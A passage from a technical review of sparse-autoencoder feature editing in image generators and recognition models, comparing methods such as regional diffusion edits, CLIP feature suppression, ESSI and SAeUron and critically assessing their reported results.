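To test whether they could change the layout, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. For a bee, for example, they added the SAE directions for "bee" at every patch in the chosen quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They made these edits in the middle block of the U-Net, which has an 8 × 8 grid. They tested ten objects in all four quarters and used a segmentation network to locate each object's centre.

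A second experiment changed style by adding a direction for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the whole picture. An edit counted as successful if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the style at all.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | LPIPS change from the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
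| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Regional edits controlled layout well only in the early stage, given that chance would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Middle-stage style edits worked and left the objects in place. In the final stage, regional edits changed small local details, and style edits changed only fine texture. The 78% success rate for final-stage style edits is misleading because it counts any increase in similarity as a success. The average increase was only 0.006, compared with 0.021 in the middle stage.

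The regional edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so some of the difference between stages could come from strength. But the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures at 400, so a higher strength seems unlikely to have helped.

Moving an object is also a different task from changing a surface. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left in the middle stage, the book stayed where it was, but a teacup in the top left turned into a book. This counts as a failure in the test, although it might suit a researcher who wants to change one region. The style edits covered the whole picture, so they don't show whether a style can be changed in only one region.

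Surkov and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to paint tiger texture onto a pirate's face and a cat's body during different ranges of the 25 steps. Starting later preserved more of the original picture, and features from up.0.1 took effect later than those from down.2.1. For stripes on a horse, it seems sensible to wait until the horse's position is settled but start well before the final stage.

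Tinaz and colleagues needed very strong edits to control the layout. They suspect that information bypassed the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and the unconditional pass of classifier-free guidance. The unconditional pass isn't a serious obstacle algebraically, because guidance still amplifies an edit made only in the conditional pass, but subtracting the feature in the unconditional pass might have reduced the strength they needed.

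### Following one feature through time

Training a separate SAE for each stage makes it hard to follow a feature across stages, because the "cartoon" feature in one SAE has no built-in link to any feature in the next. Tinaz and colleagues matched features across stages by comparing the words associated with them. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues instead train one SAE on the whole sequence of activations at a patch (*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, 2026).

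Most of an activation carries over from the previous time point, so an ordinary SAE trained on the sequence would spend much of its capacity describing what hasn't changed. Yeung and colleagues remove the predictable part first:

r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

Here a_i is the rescaled activation at time point i, and W_i and b_i give the best linear prediction of a_i from the previous time point. Each position in the grid has its own prediction. The SAE learns from the first activation and the remainders r_i, so a feature that first appears at one time point no longer has to reappear at every later one.

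The Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiment used six time points, which gives five transitions. For 59% of the new SAE's features, at least three fifths of the change (measured in squared length) fell in a single transition, compared with 37% for an SAE trained on the unprocessed sequence. The new SAE was worse at reconstructing the activations, explaining 47% of their variance instead of 58%.

The method gives an editor a different direction for each feature at each time point and position, and shows when the feature normally appears in the image. A researcher could use that timing to decide when to start adding stripes, instead of trying many ranges of steps.

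### Regional edits in diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators replace the U-Net with a transformer. Tinaz and colleagues expected these diffusion transformers to avoid the problem with skip connections. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested regional edits in three such models. Two of them, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, generate an image in one step. The third, SANA, takes several steps and was used to train SANA-Sprint.

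Each edit uses a single SAE feature. A user types a description such as "red dress", and D-Scope finds the feature whose most-activating image patches match it best. In the contrastive version, it first subtracts the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress", so that the match depends more on the colour than on the object. It then adds the feature's direction at the masked patches:

h′_(t,p) = h_(t,p) + m_p · ρ · R_t · u

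The vector h_(t,p) is the activation at patch p and step t, u is the feature direction scaled to length 1, and R_t is the typical length of an activation at that step. A strength ρ of 0.3 therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation, at any step and in any model.

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 target properties in ten contexts each. In half the cases the prompt omits the property, and in the other half it specifies something that conflicts with the property, such as a green dress when the target is red. Xu and colleagues used the image-text network SigLIP 2 to measure how much better the region matched the description after the edit, and LPIPS to measure how much the image changed outside the region.

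The single feature was compared with two references that have more information. The dense reference generates a second picture from a prompt that describes the desired result, then uses the whole difference between the two pictures' activations in the region as its direction. The other reference only generates a picture from the new prompt. The table gives results for contrastive retrieval, with ranges covering the 15 SAEs tested on each model.

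| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in the region, single feature | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Gain in the region, dense reference | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Best single-feature gain, as a share of the dense gain | 86% | 78% | 86% |
| Outside change, single feature | 0.153–0.176 | 0.047–0.056 | 0.230–0.255 |
| Outside change, dense reference | 0.147 | 0.060 | 0.219 |
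| Outside change, new prompt | 0.393 | 0.290 | 0.421 |

A single direction therefore achieves most of the gain from a method that already has a picture of the desired result. Regional edits still changed the surroundings, but far less than a new prompt did. Changing colours, textures and patterns was easier than changing state or shape, such as opening a closed umbrella. This is encouraging for stripes, and "plain shirt to striped shirt" is one of the benchmark's examples.

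Contrastive retrieval improved the average match inside the region for every SAE in every model, but it didn't reliably reduce change outside the region. Outside change fell for 14 of the 15 SAEs on Nitro-1-PixArt but only 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint, and it rose for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that a feature's most-activating patches show what it detects, while its effect on the surroundings depends on what its decoder direction adds to the network. In one example, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the outside change without making the dress any redder by their measure.

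The gains are probably somewhat too high. For each case, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the one with the best SigLIP 2 score, and they had also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature. An edit could therefore score well without looking right to a person. They chose from the same strengths for the dense reference, which makes the comparison with it fairer. But the benchmark doesn't include random directions, and even a random direction could show a small positive gain when only the best of ten scores is kept.

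Xu and colleagues also found that an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be of little use for editing. They trained 150 SAEs on the two one-step models. One, trained on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. In the middle layer, where they tested the edits, the three SAEs with the fewest searchable features gave the weakest edits on every model. Among the other SAEs, having more searchable features didn't consistently improve the edits.

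## Changing the features of recognition models, for the whole image or patch by patch

Unlike an image generator, a recognition model doesn't output a picture, so a researcher who strengthens a "stripes" feature inside one needs another way to see the result. They can either run the rest of the model and check whether its prediction changes, or give the edited activations to a separate decoder that draws a picture from them. The picture contains much more information than the prediction, but part of it comes from the decoder rather than the model being studied.

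### An edit with no position

CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, turns each image into a single vector called an embedding. One SAE trained on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures has 163,840 features, although each embedding has 1,280 numbers. About 58,000 of the features were active for at least one picture. To show what a feature does, researchers changed its activation, converted the result back to an embedding, and used the diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2 to generate a picture from it.

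The SAE explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings, and pictures drawn from its reconstructions lost some of their quality. The solution was to add back the residual, which is the part of the embedding that the SAE had missed:

e′ = ê′ + (e − ê)

Here e is the original embedding, ê is its reconstruction, and ê′ is the reconstruction after the edit. If the edit changes nothing, ê′ equals ê and the formula returns e exactly.

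A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen features had a clearly visible effect when each was added to the same template picture. Examples included features for someone holding the subject, an American robin, and three of something. The edits used 7.5 times the highest activation in the dataset, so they don't show what a feature does at its usual strength. The reviewer rated only 63% of a language model's descriptions of the features as good or great, although the model had seen both the edited templates and the most-activating photographs.

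This kind of edit can't be restricted to a horse's flank, because the embedding is one vector for the whole picture and has no patches to mask. The embedding may record something about the layout, but none of its entries correspond to the flank alone. If the picture contains two horses, adding "stripes" to the embedding doesn't determine which one gets them. Pasting the new flank into the old photograph wouldn't solve the problem either, because Kandinsky redraws the whole picture and may put the horse somewhere else.

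### Reading and editing features at each patch

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP's patch activations to recover positions, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 features and takes its input from the 11th of the model's 12 layers. A photograph has 14 × 14 patches there, so each feature has a map of where it is active. A feature for dogs' noses, for instance, is active at the patches that contain the nose.

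Their intervention was less local than their maps, because they could choose which features to change but not which patches. They replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and switched chosen features on or off. The unmodified CLIP model classified 68.25% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy was 64.82% with every SAE feature on and 0.1% with every feature off, which is chance for 1,000 classes. A footnote mentions adding the reconstruction error back, but with every feature on, that would have restored accuracy to exactly 68.25%, so the loss of 3.43 points suggests that this comparison left the error out.

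Lim and colleagues then ranked the features by how often they were active in pictures of each class. Switching off a class's top features reduced accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number became large. Their test of keeping only the top features is less convincing, because they appear to have chosen those features using each picture's true class, which passes information about the answer to the model.

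Stevens and colleagues give a procedure that avoids reconstruction error and works at any chosen patch:

1. Encode the patch's activation a as SAE features z, and reconstruct it as â.
2. Save the error a − â.
3. Change one entry of z, such as the one for blue feathers.
4. Decode the changed features and add the saved error.
5. Run the rest of the model and compare its output with the original output.

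The reconstruction cancels out, so this is the same edit that Gu and colleagues make, except that the researcher sets the feature's new activation directly instead of multiplying the old one by a factor γ.

A classifier gives only one label for a whole picture, so it can't show where an edit affected the result. Stevens and colleagues also trained a linear layer to label every patch, using activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions. The layer reached an average IoU of 35.1% on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. This is well below the best systems but enough to show which patches an edit affects.

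Their interface lets a user select individual patches and move a feature up or down, but in the beach example they suppressed "sand" at every patch. If suppression sets the feature to zero, the feature's own activation works as a mask, because there is nothing to remove at patches where it was already zero. We would then expect most of the other labels to stay the same.

Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged labels as evidence that the features work independently of each other. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the edit could not spread much through the one transformer layer that remained before the labels. A patch also keeps its label unless the edit is large enough to give another label the highest score. Comparing the label scores before and after the edit would reveal smaller effects.

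### What suppressing features did to CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report larger measurements in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They looked for tasks in which CLIP relies on the wrong evidence, then removed the features that seemed to represent that evidence. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify gender without relying on blond hair. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, it was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds without relying on the water or land in the background.

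They selected every feature whose average activation was higher by at least a threshold τ in pictures with the misleading property, and set those features to zero. They chose τ on separate validation pictures, using either a strict or a relaxed rule. Under the strict rule, they sought the best overall accuracy together with the best accuracy in the worst group. The worst group is the combination of class and misleading property that CLIP handled worst. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritised the worst group and let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4%. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, using the best layer for each edit.

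| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| Selected SAE features, strict rule | 81.11% | 24.61% |
| Selected SAE features, relaxed rule | 86.67% | 36.60% |
| Selected original coordinates, relaxed rule | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Random SAE features, relaxed rule | 78.89% | 22.59% |

The strict improvement on CelebA is small. The reported percentages all fit a group of 180 photographs, so the gain of 3.33 points would amount to six photographs, and this was the best result from 12 layers and several SAEs. The relaxed improvement is larger, at about 16 photographs. On Waterbirds, the best edit left worst-group accuracy at 36.60%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so CLIP was still relying heavily on the background.

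The CelebA features also may not have represented blond hair. If most of the blond people in the training pictures were women, features for make-up or long hair would also have higher average activations in the blond group, and removing those could also help CLIP to recognise blond men. Two findings suggest that the features did represent blond hair. The most-activating photographs showed it, and overall accuracy rose from 92.78% to 93.61% in one of the best strict results, whereas removing general evidence for "woman" should have reduced accuracy on women.

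Suppressing features that respond to writing gave the clearest benefit. CLIP can classify a photograph as a tiger because someone has written "tiger" on it. Joseph and colleagues found 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, that either became more active when misleading words were added to pictures or had directions similar to those of features that did. Suppressing them raised accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading words from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. The edit also applied to patches without the misleading words, so it could remove information from useful text, such as the name on a shop sign.

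### Drawing the edited activations

Gu and colleagues edit patch activations at the next-to-last layer of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, run the final layer, and pass its patch activations to a decoder trained to reconstruct images. The decoder doesn't reproduce a photograph perfectly, so the fair comparison for an edited picture is one decoded from unedited activations.

The photographs that most activated one bird feature had pale tail feathers, but many also showed a prominent tail, a certain pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter without changing those other properties, which suggests that the feature represents white tail feathers.

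In Gu and colleagues' prediction test, a language model was more accurate in seven of eight settings when given edited pictures as well as photographs with high and low activation. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.8 points on two bird datasets and one car dataset. On ImageNet, it rose by 0.4 points with SigLIP 2 and fell by 0.7 points with DINOv3.

They also checked whether the decoded picture contained more of the feature by running it through the original network and reading the feature's activation again. For single patch features, the activation had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of edits, compared with about half expected by chance. The average rank correlation between edit strength and the new activation was 0.71. An edit can therefore set a feature exactly inside the network and still fail to put it in the picture. The SAE, the final layer and the decoder could each be responsible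 for the failure.

Features of the whole-image vector need an extra step, because the decoder accepts only patches. Gu and colleagues compute the gradient g_p of the target feature with respect to each patch activation, then find how strongly each patch feature k affects the target:

q_(p,k) = g_p · w_k

Here w_k is the patch feature's decoder direction. A patch feature can have a large effect in principle but be absent from this picture. They therefore rank the features by

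σ_k = Σ_p | z_(p,k) · q_(p,k) |

where z_(p,k) is the feature's activation at patch p. The score is high only if the feature is both active and influential. They keep the K highest and edit each patch along Σ_k q_(p,k) · w_k, scaled to a chosen length. Ranking by influence alone is much less selective about what is present. With K = 128, 96% of the features it chose were inactive at every edited patch.

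The simpler alternative is to move the patches straight along the gradient. The table compares the two methods on the same patches with the same total edit length. A strength of 0.01 means that this length is 1% of the combined length of all patch activations. The last column is the mean squared difference from the unedited reconstruction.

| Direction | Strength | Target change inside the network | Target change after decoding and re-encoding | Change in the picture |
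|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 256 patch features | 0.01 | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.000039 |
| Full gradient | 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 256 patch features | 0.03 | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.00033 |

At the higher strength, following the full gradient greatly raised the target inside the network but lowered it in the decoded picture, which had degraded into colour shifts and artefacts. Plain pixel optimisation fails in a similar way on ordinary networks. Restricting the edit to features already active in the picture appears to prevent much of this. At the lower strength, the restricted edit gave a weaker response than the full gradient but changed the picture less than a hundredth as much.

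The success rate was also higher than for single patch features. The whole-image feature moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of edits, and the average rank correlation with strength was 0.93.

When Gu and colleagues traced a feature back in this way, the highest-ranked patch feature was mainly active outside the bird in all three of their examples. They call it an "elsewhere" feature and think it helps the network detect that an object is present. Editing it alone changed nearly the whole picture. The feature strongly influenced features for the bird's appearance, so someone who saw only that influence would probably misidentify what it represents.

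### From a brown horse to a zebra

Local edits can also be made directly to change a model's prediction. *From Activation to Intervention* cites *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) as an example of localised editing with sparse features. A counterfactual here is a version of a photograph that a classifier labels differently. The method compresses the photograph with an image autoencoder, adjusts the compressed version by gradient steps, and decodes it into the new picture.

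The adjustment has two stages. The first takes up to 25 steps without a mask and sums the gradients to show where changes affect the prediction most. The method smooths the summed gradients and removes low values to make a mask. The second stage takes up to 500 steps inside the mask and stops when the classifier gives the target label. An optional SAE adds a penalty that favours changes to only a few features, whereas Stevens and Gu and their colleagues use the SAE to supply a direction to add.

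In one test, the researchers changed pictures between "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, and "zebra". In the illustrated sorrel example, almost every version of the method produced stripes, but the stripes varied in position and quality. The table covers 100 pictures. The COUT score is higher when a change is sparse and strongly affects the classifier.

| What the method adjusts | Mask | FID (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) | Predictions changed |
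|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 82.7 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Pixels | From pixel gradients | 26.8 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Compressed image | None | 70.1 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Compressed image | From accumulated gradients | 48.6 | 0.81 | 99% |

Masked pixel edits had the best FID but by far the worst COUT, and the researchers found artefacts in the pixel edits they inspected. A faint adversarial pattern can leave the statistics of a set of pictures almost unchanged, which would explain the good FID. All four versions changed at least 95% of predictions, so that figure is almost no help in judging which version produced convincing stripes.

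Adding the SAE penalty raised COUT from 0.70 to 0.76 for edits to smiles on CelebA and from 0.75 to 0.82 for edits to age. On a higher-resolution version of the dataset, COUT rose from 0.79 to 0.88 for smiles but fell from 0.64 to 0.62 for age. The penalty therefore made the edits sparser in three of the four cases. The target is still a whole class, so an edit meant to add stripes may also add other zebra features.

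### Does a changed prediction reveal what a feature means?

Suppose a classifier's score for "blue jay" is 0.5 higher than its score for "Clark's nutcracker". Suppressing "blue feathers" reduces the gap by 0.8, so the prediction changes to Clark's nutcracker. Suppressing "pine branch" might reduce the gap by 0.6, which would change the prediction to the same bird. In another photograph with a gap of 2, neither reduction would change the prediction. A changed prediction therefore shows only that the edit reduced the gap by more than its original size. Measuring how much each edit changes the gap across many photographs would be more informative.

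The actual blue jay result is better evidence than this suggests, because the new label was a similar bird without the blue. A researcher who had predicted that label would have good reason to believe the description.

Comparing a feature with others helps only if the others are active. In the SAEs from Joseph and colleagues, typically 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features were active at a patch. Most randomly chosen features were therefore already at zero, so setting them to zero did nothing and the random control was easy to beat. Gu and colleagues tested their ranking of patch features against a fairer control, random features that were active in the picture. Relative to the size of the edit, the top-ranked features changed the target by 1.94%, the random features by 0.20%, and the lowest-ranked by 0.02%.

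The list of possible answers matters too. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a very high value at every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is

S = Σ_v (P̃_v − P_v)²

averaged over pictures, where P_v and P̃_v are the probabilities of word v before and after the edit. If the edit moves all the probability evenly onto n words that had almost none before, the score is n · (1/n)² = 1/n. Of 12,000 features from a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon".

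A feature with a high score may still have more than one meaning, since one that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5. A feature with a diffuse response can also have a clear meaning. One feature promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach", along with "ring" and "mouse". Joseph and colleagues think its real concept was missing from the vocabulary, so the model couldn't have predicted it.

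The same feature can also lead to different predictions in different models. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, a version that adds a few trained vectors to the input but leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. On the flower classes used to train those vectors, accuracy rose from 56.32% to 88.07%, but the features most active for each class were almost all the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that the adaptation mostly connected existing features to the right classes. The effect of suppressing "yellow petals" on a prediction therefore depends on how the model connects that feature to classes, as well as on the feature itself.

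Suppressing a feature tests its effects, but a name like "stripes" usually describes what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) traces a feature's activation back to the input patches that caused it. In CLIP, those patches were often different from the ones where the feature was most active, because self-attention had carried information between them. For example, a feature active on a horse's flank might be responding to the shape of its head. Removing the feature at the flank could still change the prediction, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that it detects the texture there.

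*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tests feature descriptions without editing anything. A captioning model describes each part of a picture, and a language model uses the captions and activations from five strongly activating pictures to guess what the feature detects. A language model then uses only that guess and new captions to predict the feature's activation across five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This score did not correlate with standard measures such as reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, which also did not correlate with one another. A researcher who wants to call a feature "stripes" therefore can't rely on the SAE's general quality scores, and needs to test that description on new pictures as well as the feature's effect on the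 recognition model's predictions.

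## Selecting features finer than a class and setting the strength of the edit

Even when a researcher has confirmed that one feature responds to stripes, others may too. One might detect broad stripes, another narrow ones, and another stripes on fur. If the researcher weakens only one of them, the others still produce stripes. Weakening every feature that is active on a zebra's flank also removes the fur, the shading and perhaps the zebra itself. The researcher therefore has to decide which features to change and by how much, and each decision affects the other.

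### Why one concept is spread over several features

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, but it does not require one feature per concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example from language, where an SAE may learn separate features for commas and question marks without learning one for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows.

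*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. For example, a "stripes" feature might activate on shirts and curtains but not on zebras, because a "zebra coat" feature already accounts for their stripes. The photographs that most activate the "stripes" feature would not reveal this gap. A smaller dictionary isn't a simple fix, because an SAE with too few features tends to merge properties that often occur together, such as stripes and dry grass.

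In images, a concept can also break up across space. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches of a photograph does not change an ordinary SAE's loss. Training therefore does not favour one feature that covers the whole flank over several that each cover scattered pieces of it, and the resulting activation maps have holes. Multiplying a feature by some factor changes nothing in the holes, so some of the stripes may survive the edit.

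Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the features at each patch into a smooth part s_p and a local part for edges and small objects. The training loss includes a penalty on differences between neighbouring patches p and q:

Σ w_pq · ‖s_p − s_q‖²

The weight w_pq is positive for neighbours. On synthetic data with known features, Spatial-SAE recovered the features better than ordinary SAEs did in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2 activations, its features covered more coherent regions, but it reconstructed sharp changes between patches less well.

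*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how many SAE features are needed to detect a concept and how many can be edited safely. Using only the feature most relevant to smiling, a linear classifier separated smiling from unsmiling faces with 67.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With 16 features, accuracy rose to 99.3%. But editing more than one feature changed other facial attributes more, relative to the smile, and this got worse as the strength increased. With a single feature, the change in other attributes relative to the smile stayed about the same over a wide range of strengths. The evidence for a smile seems to be spread over many features that also carry other information.

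### Grouping features by direction

Daujotas (2024), in *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP*, tried to solve this problem by editing groups of features together. This was a follow-up to the study that added features to CLIP's whole-image embedding. Daujotas trained a new SAE on 5 million images. It had 81,920 features, about a quarter of which were never active. On average, about 60 features were active in an image, often including several for the same subject or pattern.

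Daujotas argues that each of these features represents a different nuance of the subject, so they aren't redundant. Sparser SAEs had more general features but reconstructed the embeddings less accurately.

To decide which features matter, Daujotas uses activation mass, the sum of the activations in a group. Lowering the activations of fog features thinned the fog. Lowering those of an animal's features made the animal smaller until it disappeared, so even a gradual reduction can change an object's shape. The grouping has four steps:

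1. Encode the image, and keep the active features with their activations and directions.
2. Scale every direction to length 1.
3. Sort the directions into k groups by angle, using spherical k-means. This method repeatedly assigns each direction to the nearest group centre and then recalculates the centres, with strongly active features counting for more.
4. Repeat for different values of k, and keep the largest k for which every group has an activation mass of at least τ.

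Suppose an image has three stripe features with activations 9, 7 and 6, two horse features with 15 and 10, and two grass features with 12 and 11. Grouping them by subject gives masses of 22, 25 and 23. With τ = 20, k can't be more than 3, because four groups would need a mass of at least 80 and the total is 70. With τ = 5, every feature can have its own group, since even the weakest has an activation of 6. Daujotas found thresholds of 20 and 5 most useful for this SAE.

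A group of features needs a different strength from a single feature. If three directions for stripes each have length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0.8, their sum has length √(3 + 6 × 0.8), or about 2.8. Adding all three at a strength that suits one feature would make the edit nearly three times as large. If the three directions were perpendicular, their sum would have length √3, or about 1.7.

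Daujotas chose the examples by hand and didn't measure whether editing groups worked better than editing single features. Activation mass also doesn't reliably measure a feature's importance, because a weakly active feature can have a large effect on later layers. The edits apply to the whole image, but a researcher could group patch features in the same way.

People can also mislabel a group that works well. A reader noticed that the big cat in the demonstration was a leopard, not a tiger, because the generated cats were spotted or black but never striped.

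### From a named object to a set of features

Daujotas starts with an image and looks for the concepts in it, but an editor more often starts with a concept and needs to find its features. Baker developed ESSI for this task and tested it on 20 kinds of object, including horses, in SDXL Turbo. The method uses the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained.

For each object, Baker generates one picture from each of 25 prompts, such as "a horse in the jungle", and uses the segmentation model SAM 3 to outline the object. After converting the outline to the patch grid, ESSI gives each feature i a score:

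score_i = μ_i(c) / Σ_j μ_j(c) − μ_i(other) / Σ_j μ_j(other)

Here μ_i(c) is the feature's average activation inside the outlines of object c, and μ_i(other) is its average inside the outlines of the other objects. The sums run over all features. A feature scores high if it supplies a larger share of the activation on horses than on other objects, as in RIEBench's ranking.

Averaging only inside the outlines keeps the background out of the ranking. If most horse pictures showed grass, an average over whole pictures could rank a grass feature highly. Baker's prompts already reduce this risk by using the same backgrounds for every object.

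ESSI then decides how many of the top-ranked features to keep. It trains a probe, a linear classifier, to tell patches inside the outline from patches outside it, and tests the probe on the 20% of pictures it held out. ESSI looks for the smallest number of features, up to 64, with which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy it achieves with all of them. It uses a binary search, which might test 32 features first, then 16 if 32 are enough or 48 if they aren't. This takes about six or seven tests instead of 64, but it assumes that adding features never makes the probe less accurate.

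Accuracy is a lenient standard for small objects. If a horse covers 12% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "outside" is right 88% of the time. If the probe with all features is 92% accurate, the target is 0.95 × 92%, or 87.4%, so even a useless feature would pass. Averaging the accuracy inside the outline with the accuracy outside it would avoid this.

Selecting features for stripes rather than horses would also require different comparisons. On a zebra, features for fur or for an animal's body separate the flank from the grass just as well as features for stripes do. A researcher could compare striped flanks, shirts and curtains with plain ones, both when ranking the features and when training the probe. Baker's tests cover only whole objects, so they don't show how well ESSI would work for a property this fine.

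### Removing and inserting

To remove an object, ESSI changes the activation z_i of each selected feature to

z̃_i = γ · μ̄_i · z_i

and leaves the other features alone. The value μ̄_i is the feature's average activation over all patches in pictures of the object, and γ is zero or negative. The edit then changes the block's output h by the difference between the old and new features:

h′ = h − W_dec (z − z̃)

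Suppose μ̄_i is 0.5 and z_i is 2 at some patch. With γ = 0, the feature drops from 2 to 0. With γ = −4, it drops to −4, so the edit moves the activation three times as far along the feature's decoder direction. Going below zero can help when other features still partly encode the object.

To insert an object, ESSI adds the selected features at fixed levels:

h′_p = h_p + α · m_p · W_dec v

The value v_i is feature i's average activation over the SAE's training data if the feature is selected, and 0 otherwise. In Baker's tests, the mask m_p is 1 inside the outline of the subject already in the picture, so the edit might replace a bear with a horse.

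Insertion acts only inside a mask. Removal acts wherever the selected features are active, so in a picture of two horses it affects both. To change only one horse, a researcher can multiply the difference W_dec (z − z̃) by the mask value m_p. Insertion needs fixed levels because its features are usually inactive at the start, and multiplying zero by any strength gives zero.

Like the edits by Gu and colleagues, both formulas add only a difference, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the edit. Otherwise the error would change the picture at any strength, making it hard to tell what a given strength had done. The error can be large. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used two SAEs that left 18% and 20% of the variance unexplained.

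### Setting the strength with another probe

The usual way to set the strength is to generate pictures at several strengths and compare them. ESSI avoids this by training a second probe on the block's full activations. Because this probe doesn't depend on the selected features, it can still detect a horse through features the edit didn't change.

For removal, ESSI applies the edit to stored activations from the held-out pictures and searches for the weakest γ between −50 and 0 at which the probe still detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. For insertion, it trains a similar probe and searches for the weakest α between 0 and 50 at which the probe detects the new object in at least 95% of the masked patches. Both searches use bisection, and 12 halvings narrow the range to about 0.01.

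The probe covers only one block, and later blocks or the text prompt can restore the object. With strengths set automatically, ESSI removed the object from 67.6% of pictures, although the edits were meant to stop the probe from detecting it in 95% of patches.

When Baker reused the automatic removal strength to insert birds, nothing changed, which implies that the strength was zero. Switching off the selected features was evidently enough to satisfy the probe, but nearly all the birds stayed in the pictures. ESSI removed almost all of them when the strength was chosen by generating and checking pictures.

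### Comparing ESSI with SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja developed SAeUron to stop diffusion models from producing unwanted objects and styles. It ranks features with the same kind of score as ESSI, but averages over the whole picture and calculates a separate score at each denoising step. In their tests on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it used an average of 1.9 features per object. It removes an object with the same multiplication by γ · μ̄_i, but only at patches where the feature is more active than its average across all the concepts, which protects patches where it is only weakly active.

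They tuned γ separately for each object, choosing values that ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats, with −20 for horses. A strength that works for one object may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another.

Baker re-implemented SAeUron for SDXL Turbo and compared it with ESSI and three other methods. Two of these, adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing, come from research on language models. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly trains a probe and drops its least useful features. Optimal sparse probing looks for the best set of features of a given size.

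To test removal, Baker used 1,000 prompts, one for each combination of the 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. For each removed object, the first measure is the share of its 50 pictures that a classifier no longer assigns to that object. The second is the share of the other 950 pictures in which the classifier still recognises the right object. The main score is the mean of the two. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it gets near 0 on the first measure and near 1 on the second.

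For insertion, Baker used the editing precision ratio that He and colleagues introduced:

EPR = (average change in the target's score) / (average change in the other scores)

The scores are a classifier's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, and the ratio uses the absolute value of each change. If the "horse" score changes by 4 and the other 19 object scores change by an average of 2, the ratio is 2.

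The table gives results with strengths found by generating and checking pictures. The costs are for one object and include that search.

| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Mean | Editing precision ratio | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 0.960 | 2.476 | 250 quadrillion |
| ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 0.911 | 2.641 | 31 quadrillion |
| Adaptive thresholding | 69.4% | 99.6% | 0.845 | 2.520 | 31 quadrillion |
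| Optimal sparse probing | 61.5% | 99.3% | 0.804 | 1.882 | 31 quadrillion |
| CASL | 19.1% | 81.2% | 0.502 | 0.510 | 79 quadrillion |

SAeUron was better at removal, and ESSI was slightly better at insertion. In the insertion test, ESSI had the higher ratio for ten objects and SAeUron for seven, with three ties, and Baker used only one random seed.

Baker emphasises the difference in computation. Selecting features takes ESSI 27.8 trillion operations and SAeUron 250 quadrillion, about 9,000 times as many. But SAeUron's figure includes the search for a strength, because it tests each of eight feature counts with each of seven strengths. ESSI's scores in the table also depend on a search, which takes a further 30.6 quadrillion operations. Including that search, ESSI used about an eighth as many operations as SAeUron.

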